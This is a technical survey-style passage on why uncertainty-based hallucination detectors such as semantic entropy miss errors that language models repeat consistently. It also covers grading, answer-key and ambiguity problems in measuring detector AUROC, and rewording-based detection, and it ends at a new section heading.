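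### Reasoning that leads to the same mistake

Althoubi found that a model's wrong answers coincide more often when it reasons before answering, which a preference for certain option positions can't easily explain. On GPQA, the probability that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched rose from 0.65 to 0.77 with reasoning switched on. The weights and the options were the same in both modes, so any fixed preference for a letter should have affected both equally. The effect also appeared on maths problems that had no options.

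Reasoning increased how often a model's wrong answers matched, even when Althoubi compared only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Althoubi used this criterion because reasoning makes a model more accurate, so the problems it still gets wrong may be ones with a single tempting mistake. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough problems that met this criterion, and matches rose in all nine, by a median of 0.12.

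This is good evidence that reasoning concentrates errors, at least in the two Qwen3 models in the experiment, but it doesn't show how. The samples may all contain the same false assumption early on, or they may reach the same wrong answer through different reasoning. Telling these apart would require comparing the reasoning step by step, but Althoubi compared only final answers.

### Do different models repeat the same errors?

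If repeated errors come from widespread misconceptions, models trained on similar text should share them. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, Ding counted how often they chose the same wrong option, and estimated how often they would match based only on each model's general preference for certain letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected rate |
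|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Shared training text could explain the excess, but so could mistakes in the answer key. On one question, all four models chose D, although the answer key lists B.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found much less overlap on free-form questions. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6%. The two results are compatible because Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong and that had just three wrong options, while Tan and colleagues included questions that the larger Llama model may have answered correctly. Still, the low overlap is some evidence against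 the idea that most repeated errors are common misconceptions, unless larger models mostly avoid those misconceptions.

### What remains unexplained

Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training, and call for controlled experiments to find out. The experiments on invented people and synthetic datasets are controlled, but they show what can cause a confident error, not what usually does. None of these studies traces a repeated error in a widely used model to the training passages that caused it, or estimates what share of such errors each cause accounts for.

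The causes of a repeated error are hard to separate because they can produce identical samples. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model might answer "Sydney" ten times because many web pages make that mistake, or because accurate pages often mention Sydney and Australia together. It might also have learned that the capital is Canberra and give the wrong answer only after a certain kind of prompt. Removing false pages from the training data would help in the first case but do little in the other two.

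## How often do repeated errors pass as reliable?

In the studies that allow a calculation, repeated errors make up about 12% to 85% of a model's mistakes. The share depends on the model, the questions and how strictly researchers define repetition. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes can be more consistent, so a detector's AUROC can fall as the model improves.

### Repeated errors and model size

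Tan and colleagues marked a model's greedy answer to each question as right or wrong. For every wrong answer, they sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if an entailment model classified all 16 answers as equivalent, and inconsistent otherwise.

Five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion answered questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

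When larger models make fewer errors overall but just as many self-consistent ones, the self-consistent share of errors rises. Suppose a small model makes 300 errors on 1,000 questions and a larger one makes 100, and 60 of each model's errors are self-consistent. The share is then 20% for the small model and 60% for the larger one. These numbers are invented, because Tan and colleagues published their counts as charts.

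The trend doesn't show that models keep getting the same questions wrong. A larger model might correct some of the small model's repeated errors and start repeating errors on questions where the small model's wrong answers varied. Mistakes in the answer key would also leave a steady number of apparent repeated errors, because a better model gives the right answer more consistently and the grader marks it wrong each time.

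The low temperature makes repetition more likely. If a one-word wrong answer has a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1 and its only alternative has 0.05, all 15 samples match the wrong answer 46% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.997, and all 15 match it 96% of the time. The strict equivalence test reduces the number of errors counted as self-consistent, because wrongly separating even one of the 16 answers from the rest makes the error count as inconsistent.

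*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a lower figure for Llama 3 8B on SQuAD. The model produced identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations. That count leaves out errors that the model repeated in different words.

### How semantic entropy does on each kind of error

Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset. One combined correct answers with self-consistent errors, and the other combined correct answers with the same number of inconsistent errors. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy on each.

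| Model | SciQ, self-consistent | SciQ, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost directly from the definition. If the detector counted clusters in the same samples that defined the errors, every self-consistent error would have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Unanimous correct answers would tie with these errors, and all other correct answers would look riskier. The AUROC would then be half the fraction of correct answers that are unanimous, so it could never exceed 0.5. If 80% of correct answers were unanimous, it would be 0.40.

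Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, so the detector can't have worked exactly this way. It used ten samples per question instead of 15, and it may have weighted the answers by their probabilities. But the scores are so close to the limit that they mainly confirm how Tan and colleagues selected the errors.

Methods that don't compare answers give more informative scores, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't force those scores down. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the average token probability had an AUROC of 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.62 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.80 and 0.68. The model's repeated errors must therefore resemble its correct answers in ways other than consistency.

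### What an overall AUROC hides

Most evaluations report one AUROC for all errors together. If a fraction r of the wrong answers are self-consistent, a randomly chosen wrong answer is self-consistent with probability r. With the same correct answers in both comparisons, the overall AUROC is therefore

$$A = r\,A_{\text{self-consistent}} + (1-r)\,A_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

The figures for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA are 0.52 and 0.92. If 20% of the errors are self-consistent, the overall AUROC is

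$$0.2\times 0.52+0.8\times 0.92=0.84$$

If 60% are, it is 0.68. Even at 0.84, the detector does no better than chance on a fifth of the errors, but a reader who sees only that figure could easily assume it does fairly well on all of them.

The next table applies these figures to the two invented models above. The last row shows the best case for agreement, in which the detector passes every correct answer and stops every inconsistent error.

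| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | 300 | 100 |
| Self-consistent errors | 60 | 60 |
| Overall AUROC | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Wrong answers among those passed | 7.9% | 6.3% |

The AUROC falls sharply, but a user of the larger model gets a slightly more reliable set of answers because the same 60 errors are mixed with more correct ones. The detector contributes less with the larger model. It cuts the error rate from 30% to 7.9% with the smaller model, but only from 10% to 6.3% with the larger one.

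This example assumes that the AUROC for each kind of error is the same for both models. Althoubi's comparison of two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off gives some evidence from real models. On MATH-500, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's single-answer accuracy from 84% to 95%. The table gives the AUROC of agreement for both Qwen3 models, on MATH-500 and on four other benchmarks combined.

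| Model | Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3 8B | Four other benchmarks | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3 32B | MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3 32B | Four other benchmarks | 0.893 | 0.830 |

AUROC fell in all four comparisons, but the results for single benchmarks are less clear. Agreement did better without reasoning on only three of the five benchmarks. On GPQA, the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC barely moved, from 0.735 to 0.742, while its accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Combining benchmarks also means comparing wrong answers from one with correct answers from another, so a change in the mix could account for part of the fall.

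Huang and colleagues report a much larger drop in semantic entropy's AUROC, from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. They resampled the tuned models' confident errors, so the 0.51 may describe mainly those. If so, the right comparison is with Tan and colleagues' figures for self-consistent errors, not with an overall AUROC. The tuned models were also less accurate than the base models on these questions, so the result does not show a detector getting worse as the model improves.

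### Error rates when most samples agree

Ding's July 2026 audit measured how often answers with high agreement were wrong for the three OpenAI models it tested, using questions from GPQA and from AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Agreement correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). Wrong answers can vary much more on AIME, which has a thousand possible integer answers, than on GPQA, which has three wrong options per question. The lowest correlation, 0.20, corresponds to an AUROC of at most about 0.62, and the highest, 0.59, to at most about 0.87.

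On GPQA, 77% of GPT-4.1's results had at least 80% agreement, and 48% of those were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Model on GPQA | Majority answer wrong, all results | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Share of all errors with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
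| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

Keeping only the GPT-4.1 answers on which at least 80% of samples agreed would have discarded nearly a quarter of its answers and lowered its error rate by only four percentage points, from 52% to about 48%. The same rule lowered the error rate by 14 points for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning.

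The students who collected the data did not record which version of each model they used. Althoubi notes that this limits how precisely the 48% can be interpreted. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with dated versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, using one fixed prompt and 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, but GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of them and GPT-4.1 mini on 63%. This result supports the finding that GPT-4.1 is more consistent but not more accurate. The test was too small to confirm that agreement predicts correctness less well for GPT-4.1.

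A smaller check on Claude models gave similar results. With ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The error rate at that level of agreement was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet was also slightly more accurate overall than Opus, at 63% against 58%. Ding could not control the temperature or switch off the models' internal reasoning, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4.1.

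Agreement was still useful for deciding how many samples to draw. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed. It needed an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer, and the majority answer was wrong as often as with all 50. For GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, the rule needed 82% fewer samples. The rule works because more samples are unlikely to change a settled majority, whether or not that majority is right.

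Using agreement to choose between models worked badly in a simulation by Ding. The system passed questions with low agreement to a more expensive model, but its accuracy on GPQA peaked at 36%, while GPT-4.1 mini alone reached 40%. The low-agreement questions often went to GPT-4.1, which was no more accurate than the cheaper model.

### Three rates from the same errors

Studies of repeated errors report at least three different rates, which can differ greatly. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) includes enough data to calculate all three. The study tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions, mostly multiple-choice items from professional exams. Each result compares the answer to an original question with the answers to three altered versions, such as paraphrases, translations or copies with irrelevant text added. This is a harder test of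 consistency than asking the same question four times.

They counted a result as highly consistent if its score, which is one minus the normalized entropy of the answers, was at least 0.8. With four multiple-choice answers, a three-to-one split scores only 0.59, so a result passes only if all four agree. Of 23,170 results, 20,792 were highly consistent and 2,014 were wrong. Both were true of 1,213. These consistent errors were

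- 5.2% of all results
- 60% of all wrong results
- 5.8% of the highly consistent results

None of these rates can be converted into another without more information. Let e be the overall error rate, s the share of errors with high agreement and h the share of answers with high agreement. Consistent errors then make up a fraction es of all answers, and the error rate at high agreement is

$$\frac{e\,s}{h}$$

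For the financial questions, e is 0.087, s is 0.60 and h is 0.90. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the values are 0.52, 0.71 and 0.77. The share of errors with high agreement, s, is fairly similar in both. But an answer with high agreement is wrong 5.8% of the time on the financial questions and 48% of the time on GPQA, mainly because GPT-4.1 got far more of its questions wrong.

The 60% figure can sound more alarming than it should because almost 90% of the results were highly consistent. Most errors would have fallen in that group even if consistency had been only weakly related to correctness. Consistency was informative, since 34% of the less consistent results were wrong, and filtering them out reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

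Zhang and colleagues also report that in 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors (77.7%), the wrong answers were identical across all the altered versions. Exactly 942 of the consistent errors came from the three multiple-choice datasets, and the other 271 came from the dataset of free-form calculations. The 77.7% therefore probably reflects the answer format more than the models' behaviour, because consistent errors on a multiple-choice question would have to repeat the same answer, and the count of identical answers seems to have left out free-form ones.

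Question difficulty can change the error rate among unanimous answers even when the model and the number of samples stay the same. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3 8B answer each medical question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong, or 13.4%. On MedXpertQA, which contains expert-level questions, the rate was 79.0%. The model's accuracy on MedXpertQA was close to guessing, so many unanimous answers would have been wrong even if correct answers were much more likely to be unanimous.

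Studies also define repetition differently. If a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95, that answer will appear in all four of four samples 81% of the time, in all eight of eight samples 66% of the time, and in all 50 of 50 samples only 8% of the time. However, it will almost always appear in at least 80% of 50 samples. One study could therefore count the answer as a repeated error while another does not, even though the model behaved the same way. Simhi and colleagues' range of 10% to 40% uses another definition, based on a probability threshold.

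### Measurements on newer models

Two studies from September and October 2026 cover more recent models. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied financial questions, asked models whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement. Each model judged each statement 12 times, three times in each of four prompt formats that varied which other statements it saw and had to judge.

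The rates below cover 93 judgments, each from a different contract. The last column gives the share of all wrong responses that came from judgments with 12 identical wrong answers.

| Model | Judgments with 12 identical answers | Wrong among those | Share of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 14% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 11% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 8% | 42% |

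The group also tested GPT-6 Astra on only 30 other judgments. It gave the same answer all 12 times on 28 of them, and six of those 28 answers were wrong. These six judgments produced 72 of its 85 wrong responses, or 85%. On the same 30 judgments, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same wrong answer all 12 times on one, which accounted for 12 of its 48 wrong responses, or 25%. With so few judgments, a few questions could reverse the order of the two models, but the difference shows how much the share of wrong responses that come from repeated errors can vary between models on the same questions.

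In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,700 difficult multiple-choice questions. About 70% of the questions were graduate-level, and the rest came from law exams. They set the models to a low level of reasoning and showed each model every question with its options in up to eight orders. Each option kept its letter when it moved, so a preference for a particular letter could make a model's answers agree, but a preference for the first or last position could not.

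GPT-6.1-sol chose the same option in all eight orders on 80.9% of the questions, and 21.5% of those unanimous answers were wrong. That is about 17% of all questions. It got 28.5% of the questions wrong in their original order, so it repeated roughly six in ten of those errors in every other order.

Across the six models, between 17.8% and 21.5% of unanimous answers were wrong, although overall accuracy ranged from about 56% to 72%. Unanimous answers from the less accurate models were not much less reliable, but some of these models gave them far less often. When Song and colleagues repeated each question eight times in its original order, GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer every time on 82.0% of the questions and GLM-5.3-Flash on only 42.1%.

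In both studies, the models chose from a fixed set of answers, but semantic entropy was designed for free-form text. The AUROC figures for free-form text that separate self-consistent errors from inconsistent ones still come from models released in 2024.

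## How far can the measured failure rates be trusted?

The published rates show that both failures are common enough to matter, but many of the figures could be quite inaccurate. Crude grading and faulty answer keys make repeated errors look more common than they are, while strict equivalence tests make them look rarer. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, so the net effect is unclear.

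### Grading by shared words

To test a detector, researchers must first label each answer right or wrong. Many have done this by measuring how many words the answer shares with the dataset's reference answer. This method can label a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently, which is the same mistake a crude detector makes when it treats two correct answers as different.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference is "1813". The usual form of Rouge-L combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that match. Here those shares are 1/12 and 1, which gives

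$$\frac{2\times\frac{1}{12}\times 1}{\frac{1}{12}+1}=\frac{2}{13}\approx 0.15$$

The paper's threshold for a correct answer is 0.3, so this answer counts as wrong. When the reference is one word, any answer of six or more words fails, even if it is correct. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes because it scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

The paper compared Rouge-L grades with those of a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, for two models on three sets of factual questions. When the prompt contained no example answers, Mistral 7B got 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions right according to Rouge-L and 39.0% according to the judge. If the judge was right, at least a third of the answers Rouge-L marked wrong were correct. Any of these that the model gave every time would look like a self-consistent error. Adding five short example answers to the prompt narrowed the gap, with 20.9% right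 according to Rouge-L and 35.8% according to the judge.

The choice of grader also changed which detector looked best. The table shows average AUROC over the three datasets, without example answers. Perplexity is a score based on the average probability of an answer's tokens.

| Risk score | Mistral 7B, Rouge-L | Mistral 7B, judge | Llama 3.1 8B, Rouge-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
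| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length of the answer | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |

Flagging long answers beat every other method for both models when Rouge-L graded the answers, but semantic entropy came first when the judge graded them. Switching from Rouge-L to the judge lowered semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.07 for Mistral but raised it slightly for Llama. On TriviaQA, the switch raised it from 0.769 to 0.832 for Llama. Word-overlap grading can therefore bias a detector's AUROC in either direction.

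The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where AUROC fell from 0.852 under Rouge-L to 0.584. That is a 31% drop relative to the Rouge-L score. The paper gets 45.9% by dividing the difference by the lower score.

Three people also graded 200 of Mistral's answers. They considered 74% of the answers the judge had rejected to be wrong, but only 40% of those Rouge-L had rejected. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and Rouge-L disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers. They must have agreed on some of the sample, although an appendix describes it as made up of disagreements. Each rejected 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong, which would be impossible if they had disagreed on every answer.

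### Errors that favour some detectors

Grading errors do less harm when they are random. Suppose a fraction *a* of the answers graded correct are really wrong, and a fraction *b* of those graded wrong are really correct. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of A will have a measured AUROC of

$$0.5+(1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.25, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the better detector still scores higher on average.

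*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ranking of detectors becomes unreliable when the grader and the detector share a bias. The clearest case is answer length. Rouge-L tends to reject long answers and some detectors give them higher risk scores, so both can flag a long answer that is correct. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a correlation between semantic entropy and answer length of 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

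Santilli and colleagues compared eight detectors under seven graders, using four models and four datasets. Detectors that used only answer length did fairly well when the grader relied on shared words or embeddings, but ranked last when a language model did the grading. Four people labelled each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders matched their labels most closely. Measuring only how much of the reference appears in the answer removes the penalty for length, but then a model can pass by listing several guesses.

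Santilli and colleagues list two of the best-known papers, the Oxford papers on semantic entropy, among those that graded answers by word overlap. One of the two, by Farquhar and colleagues, also used a language model as judge. The AUROC figures in both papers may therefore be somewhat too high or too low, and nobody can tell which without regrading the original answers.

A language-model judge can be biased, and Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as both judge and part of the detector. In their main experiments, Matta and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model both to answer questions and to judge the answers. They then tested nine more models with the same judge. Tan and colleagues' judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the models they tested. The judge sees the reference answer, which leaves less room for favouritism, and a manual check of 300 grades found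 only one disagreement.

Studies also differ in how they treat refusals. Tan and colleagues leave them out, while *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a hallucination. With example answers in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 692 of 3,610 questions on NQ-Open and 924 of 4,150 on SQuAD. If a model refuses a question every time and the comparison step groups the refusals together, the question counts as a "wrong" answer with zero entropy. Counting refusals as errors can therefore inflate the number of repeated errors, even though a user is unlikely to mistake a refusal for a reliable answer.

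### Faulty and incomplete answer keys

Even a perfect judge can only check an answer against the reference. If the reference is wrong and the model consistently gives the true answer, that answer is counted as a self-consistent error.

The bias grows as models improve, because the number of wrong reference answers stays the same while the number of real errors falls. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 30 have wrong reference answers. Two models always answer those 30 correctly, and 30% of each model's real errors are self-consistent.

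| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 200 | 50 |
| Real self-consistent errors | 60 | 15 |
| Measured errors | 230 | 80 |
| Measured self-consistent errors | 90 | 45 |
| Measured self-consistent share | 39% | 56% |

The true share is 30% for both models, but the stronger one appears to repeat its errors far more often.

Ding acknowledges that a minority of the GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, and that this inflates the rate of confident errors. GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models all missed six of the 46 questions they had in common, including one on which all four chose D and the key lists B. On two other questions where the key lists B, every participant who asked them got a majority for C, across several models and prompts. Agreement among models can't settle whether the key is wrong, because they may share a mistake. An expert would have to check.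 Ding doesn't report how many of the questions are faulty.

Errors in the answer key can change the failure rate substantially when the sample is small. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 42 of 48 questions and was wrong on about 15 of them, or 36%. If the key was wrong on one of those 15 and Opus was right, the rate would be 33%. If the key was wrong on all six questions that every model missed, and Opus had answered them correctly with high agreement, the rate would be 21%. The true figure is probably closer to 36% than to 21%, since several models often miss the same hard question.

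Reference answers can also be correct but incomplete. One question in *The Illusion of Progress* asks for one element that a topographic map shows. The reference answer is "Relief", so Rouge-L marks "Elevation" as wrong. A model that answers "Elevation" ten times then counts as repeating an error. "Species richness" was a similar case in the study by Simhi and colleagues, even though the researchers had already tried to remove synonyms.

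A repeated error can also be marked correct if the answer key contains the same misconception. This is probably less common, because the key and the model would both have to be wrong in the same way.

### Questions with more than one reading

AmbigQA is a dataset of real search queries that lists answers for the different readings of a query, and more than half of its queries are ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) quotes one of them, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could be about anagrams or dyslexia. Even in TriviaQA, which researchers usually treat as having one answer per question, a language model labelled about 16% of the questions as underspecified.

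If the sampled answers split between two readings of an ambiguous question, entropy is high even when every answer is right, so the detector appears to raise a false alarm. If the model always picks a reading that the answer key leaves out, its correct answer is scored as a self-consistent error. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that agreement does not show that a question was clear, since answers based on different readings can coincide.

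Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. On highly ambiguous ones, the error rate was similar whether semantic entropy was low or high. Giving the error predictor information about which questions were ambiguous improved the performance of some scores by more than 10 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, and it helped even on TriviaQA.

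Other tests differ on the size of the effect. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that worked well on unambiguous questions performed close to chance on ambiguous ones. *MAQA* found a much smaller drop on ambiguous questions and suggests this is because most of those questions still call for a single answer.

The measured failure rates also depend on the grading rule. Goloburda and colleagues counted a response to a vague question as correct only if the model asked for clarification. The models almost never did, so nearly every consistent answer to a vague question counted as a confident error. When they mixed these questions with clear ones, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.589 to 0.444. This drop partly reflects how they defined a correct response, since an ordinary benchmark would have accepted some of the same answers.

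Researchers can't rid a test set of ambiguous questions by removing those with high entropy. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) tried to separate 1,141 ambiguous AmbigQA questions from 830 unambiguous ones using semantic entropy. Ordinary entropy had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53, about chance. It reached 0.66 to 0.78 on questions from another dataset with some of their information deliberately removed.

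Vashurin and colleagues propose generating possible clarifications of a question and estimating how much uncertainty would disappear if the intended meaning were known. For "Who won the race?", much of the uncertainty should disappear once the question names the race. The method raised the AUROC on AmbigQA to between 0.60 and 0.67, still too low to filter questions reliably.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) calls AmbigQA's human labels of ambiguity rather subjective and notes that a question people call ambiguous may not be ambiguous to the model. If the model always takes the reading used in the answer key, the ambiguity doesn't distort the measurement. The share of questions labeled ambiguous in a dataset is therefore probably larger than the share that distorts its results.

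### How a strict equivalence test hides repeated errors

The number of self-consistent errors a study finds depends on how it decides that two answers are the same. Tan and colleagues require all 16 answers to match, which means the entailment model has to match 120 pairs. If it wrongly judges even one pair to be different, a repeated error is counted as inconsistent.

Answers with identical wording almost always match, so the risk depends mainly on how many different wordings the 16 answers contain. With m wordings, the test has to match m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The table shows how many truly repeated errors would stay in the right group if the test wrongly separated each pair with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

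| Different wordings | Pairs of wordings | 1% false splits | 5% false splits | 10% false splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 4 | 6 | 94% | 74% | 53% |
| 8 | 28 | 75% | 24% | 5% |
| 16 | 120 | 30% | 0.2% | Almost none |

If 40% of a model's errors are self-consistent, each expressed in four wordings, a test with 5% false splits would report only 29%. Short answers such as names often have just one or two wordings, so the shortfall may be small on TriviaQA and SciQ, but it would be much larger for full sentences. False splits also tend to occur together, for instance when one answer is unusually long, and when they do, the test misses fewer of these errors than the table shows.

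False merges have the opposite effect. If 15 answers are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne", a single wrong match between the two could make a nearly repeated error count as fully repeated. This would take more false merges when the wrong answers vary more, so the strict definition should mostly undercount repeated errors.

The undercount could also affect the trend with model size. If larger models word their answers more uniformly, the test would miss fewer of their repeated errors, and the number of these errors would seem to hold steady or rise even if it fell slightly. Tan and colleagues don't report how much the wording varied.

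The same entailment criterion also helps make semantic entropy look better on inconsistent errors. When the test mistakenly splits a repeated error, that error is counted as inconsistent. The detector then draws new samples and is likely to split them again, which gives the error a high entropy. This counts as a successful detection, even though the model actually repeats the wrong answer. The test also mistakenly splits correct answers, which lowers AUROC, so the two effects partly cancel.

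Tan and colleagues used a low sampling temperature, 0.5, which raises the count of repeated errors. Lamb and colleagues found that fixed temperatures such as 0.5 can make a model look systematically overconfident about the meaning of its answers. A study that used temperature 1 and a more lenient equivalence test might report a similar total made up of different errors.

### Questions and models that researchers have tested

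Most of the figures come from short factual questions or multiple choice, and many come from small models. Tan and colleagues used two datasets and models released in 2024. Lamb and colleagues published in 2026 but tested three models from 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Vashurin and colleagues mostly used two small Gemma models for their text experiments. A practical reason for this choice is that many of the methods researchers compare need token probabilities or internal activations, which open models provide.

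Multiple-choice questions tend to overstate how often errors repeat, because they offer so few wrong answers. They also can't reveal the paraphrase problem, since the detector only has to compare letters. Short factual answers leave less room for paraphrase than full sentences do, so false-split rates measured on them are probably too low for chatbots that answer in full sentences.

Hard benchmarks overstate how often high-agreement answers are wrong in everyday use. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 had an error rate of 52% overall and 48% among high-agreement answers. If its overall error rate had been 10%, and the same share of errors and the same share of all answers had shown high agreement, the error rate among high-agreement answers would have been about 9%.

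Old and small models make more errors than current models, so tests on them overstate how many wrong answers a user will see. But if the trend found by Tan and colleagues continues, these tests understate how large a share of the errors that remain in current models will repeat. Goloburda and colleagues left out reasoning models because long chains of reasoning can diverge and build up errors in ways the tested methods were not designed for. Ding's main audit did not include reasoning models either.

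The 2026 measurements on newer models partly fill these gaps, but only for fixed sets of answers. To measure how often a current model repeats an error in free-form text, researchers would need to run the model on open questions with checked reference answers and have people decide which of its answers are equivalent.

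## Can rephrasing, a second model or internal activations expose a repeated error?

Drawing more samples from the same prompt can't expose an error that the model makes every time. To find one, a detector has to change the question, ask a different model, or use something other than the text of the answers. Each approach catches some repeated errors and misses others. Probes, small classifiers that predict correctness from a model's internal activations, have done best in published tests, but they need labelled answers to train on and often fail on new kinds of question.

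### Asking in different words

Sampling repeats the same prompt and varies only the answer. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.98 when asked "What is the capital of Australia?" Ten samples will all be "Sydney" 82% of the time. If a program instead asks the question in ten wordings, and the model answers "Canberra" to three of them, the entropy is 0.61 and the detector can flag the error.

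*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early detector that rephrases questions to expose repeated errors. In the paper's example, a model repeatedly denies that 3691 is prime and names false factors such as 7 and 13. The same model correctly answers yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one.

SAC3 has a language model write ten rewordings of a question and discards any that change its meaning. The target model answers each rewording once. A language model then compares the original question and answer, taken together, with each new question and answer. It needs the questions too, because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors other than itself and one?" The risk score is the share of the k rewordings whose answers conflict with the original one:

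$$Z=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d_j$$

Here d_j is 1 for a conflict and 0 for agreement. The three rewordings in the 3691 example all conflict with the original answer, so the score is 1. Resampling the original question gives a score of 0.

The table shows the AUROC of both approaches with GPT-3.5 as the target model. HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining several facts.

| Questions | Resampling the answer | Rewording the question |
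|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| Did a senator from this state attend this college? | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| NQ-Open | 0.705 | 0.772 |

The first two results overstate how well the method works. Every number in the first set is prime, so a model that answered "yes" to all the rewordings would get a perfect score even if it couldn't recognise a prime. The senator set has a similar problem because the correct answer is always no. The gains of about 0.07 on the other two sets are a better guide, although those sets mix repeated errors with varying ones.

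Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after about five rewordings and suggested using two to four. A study from October 2026 indicates that two to four is often too few.

### Errors that survive rewording

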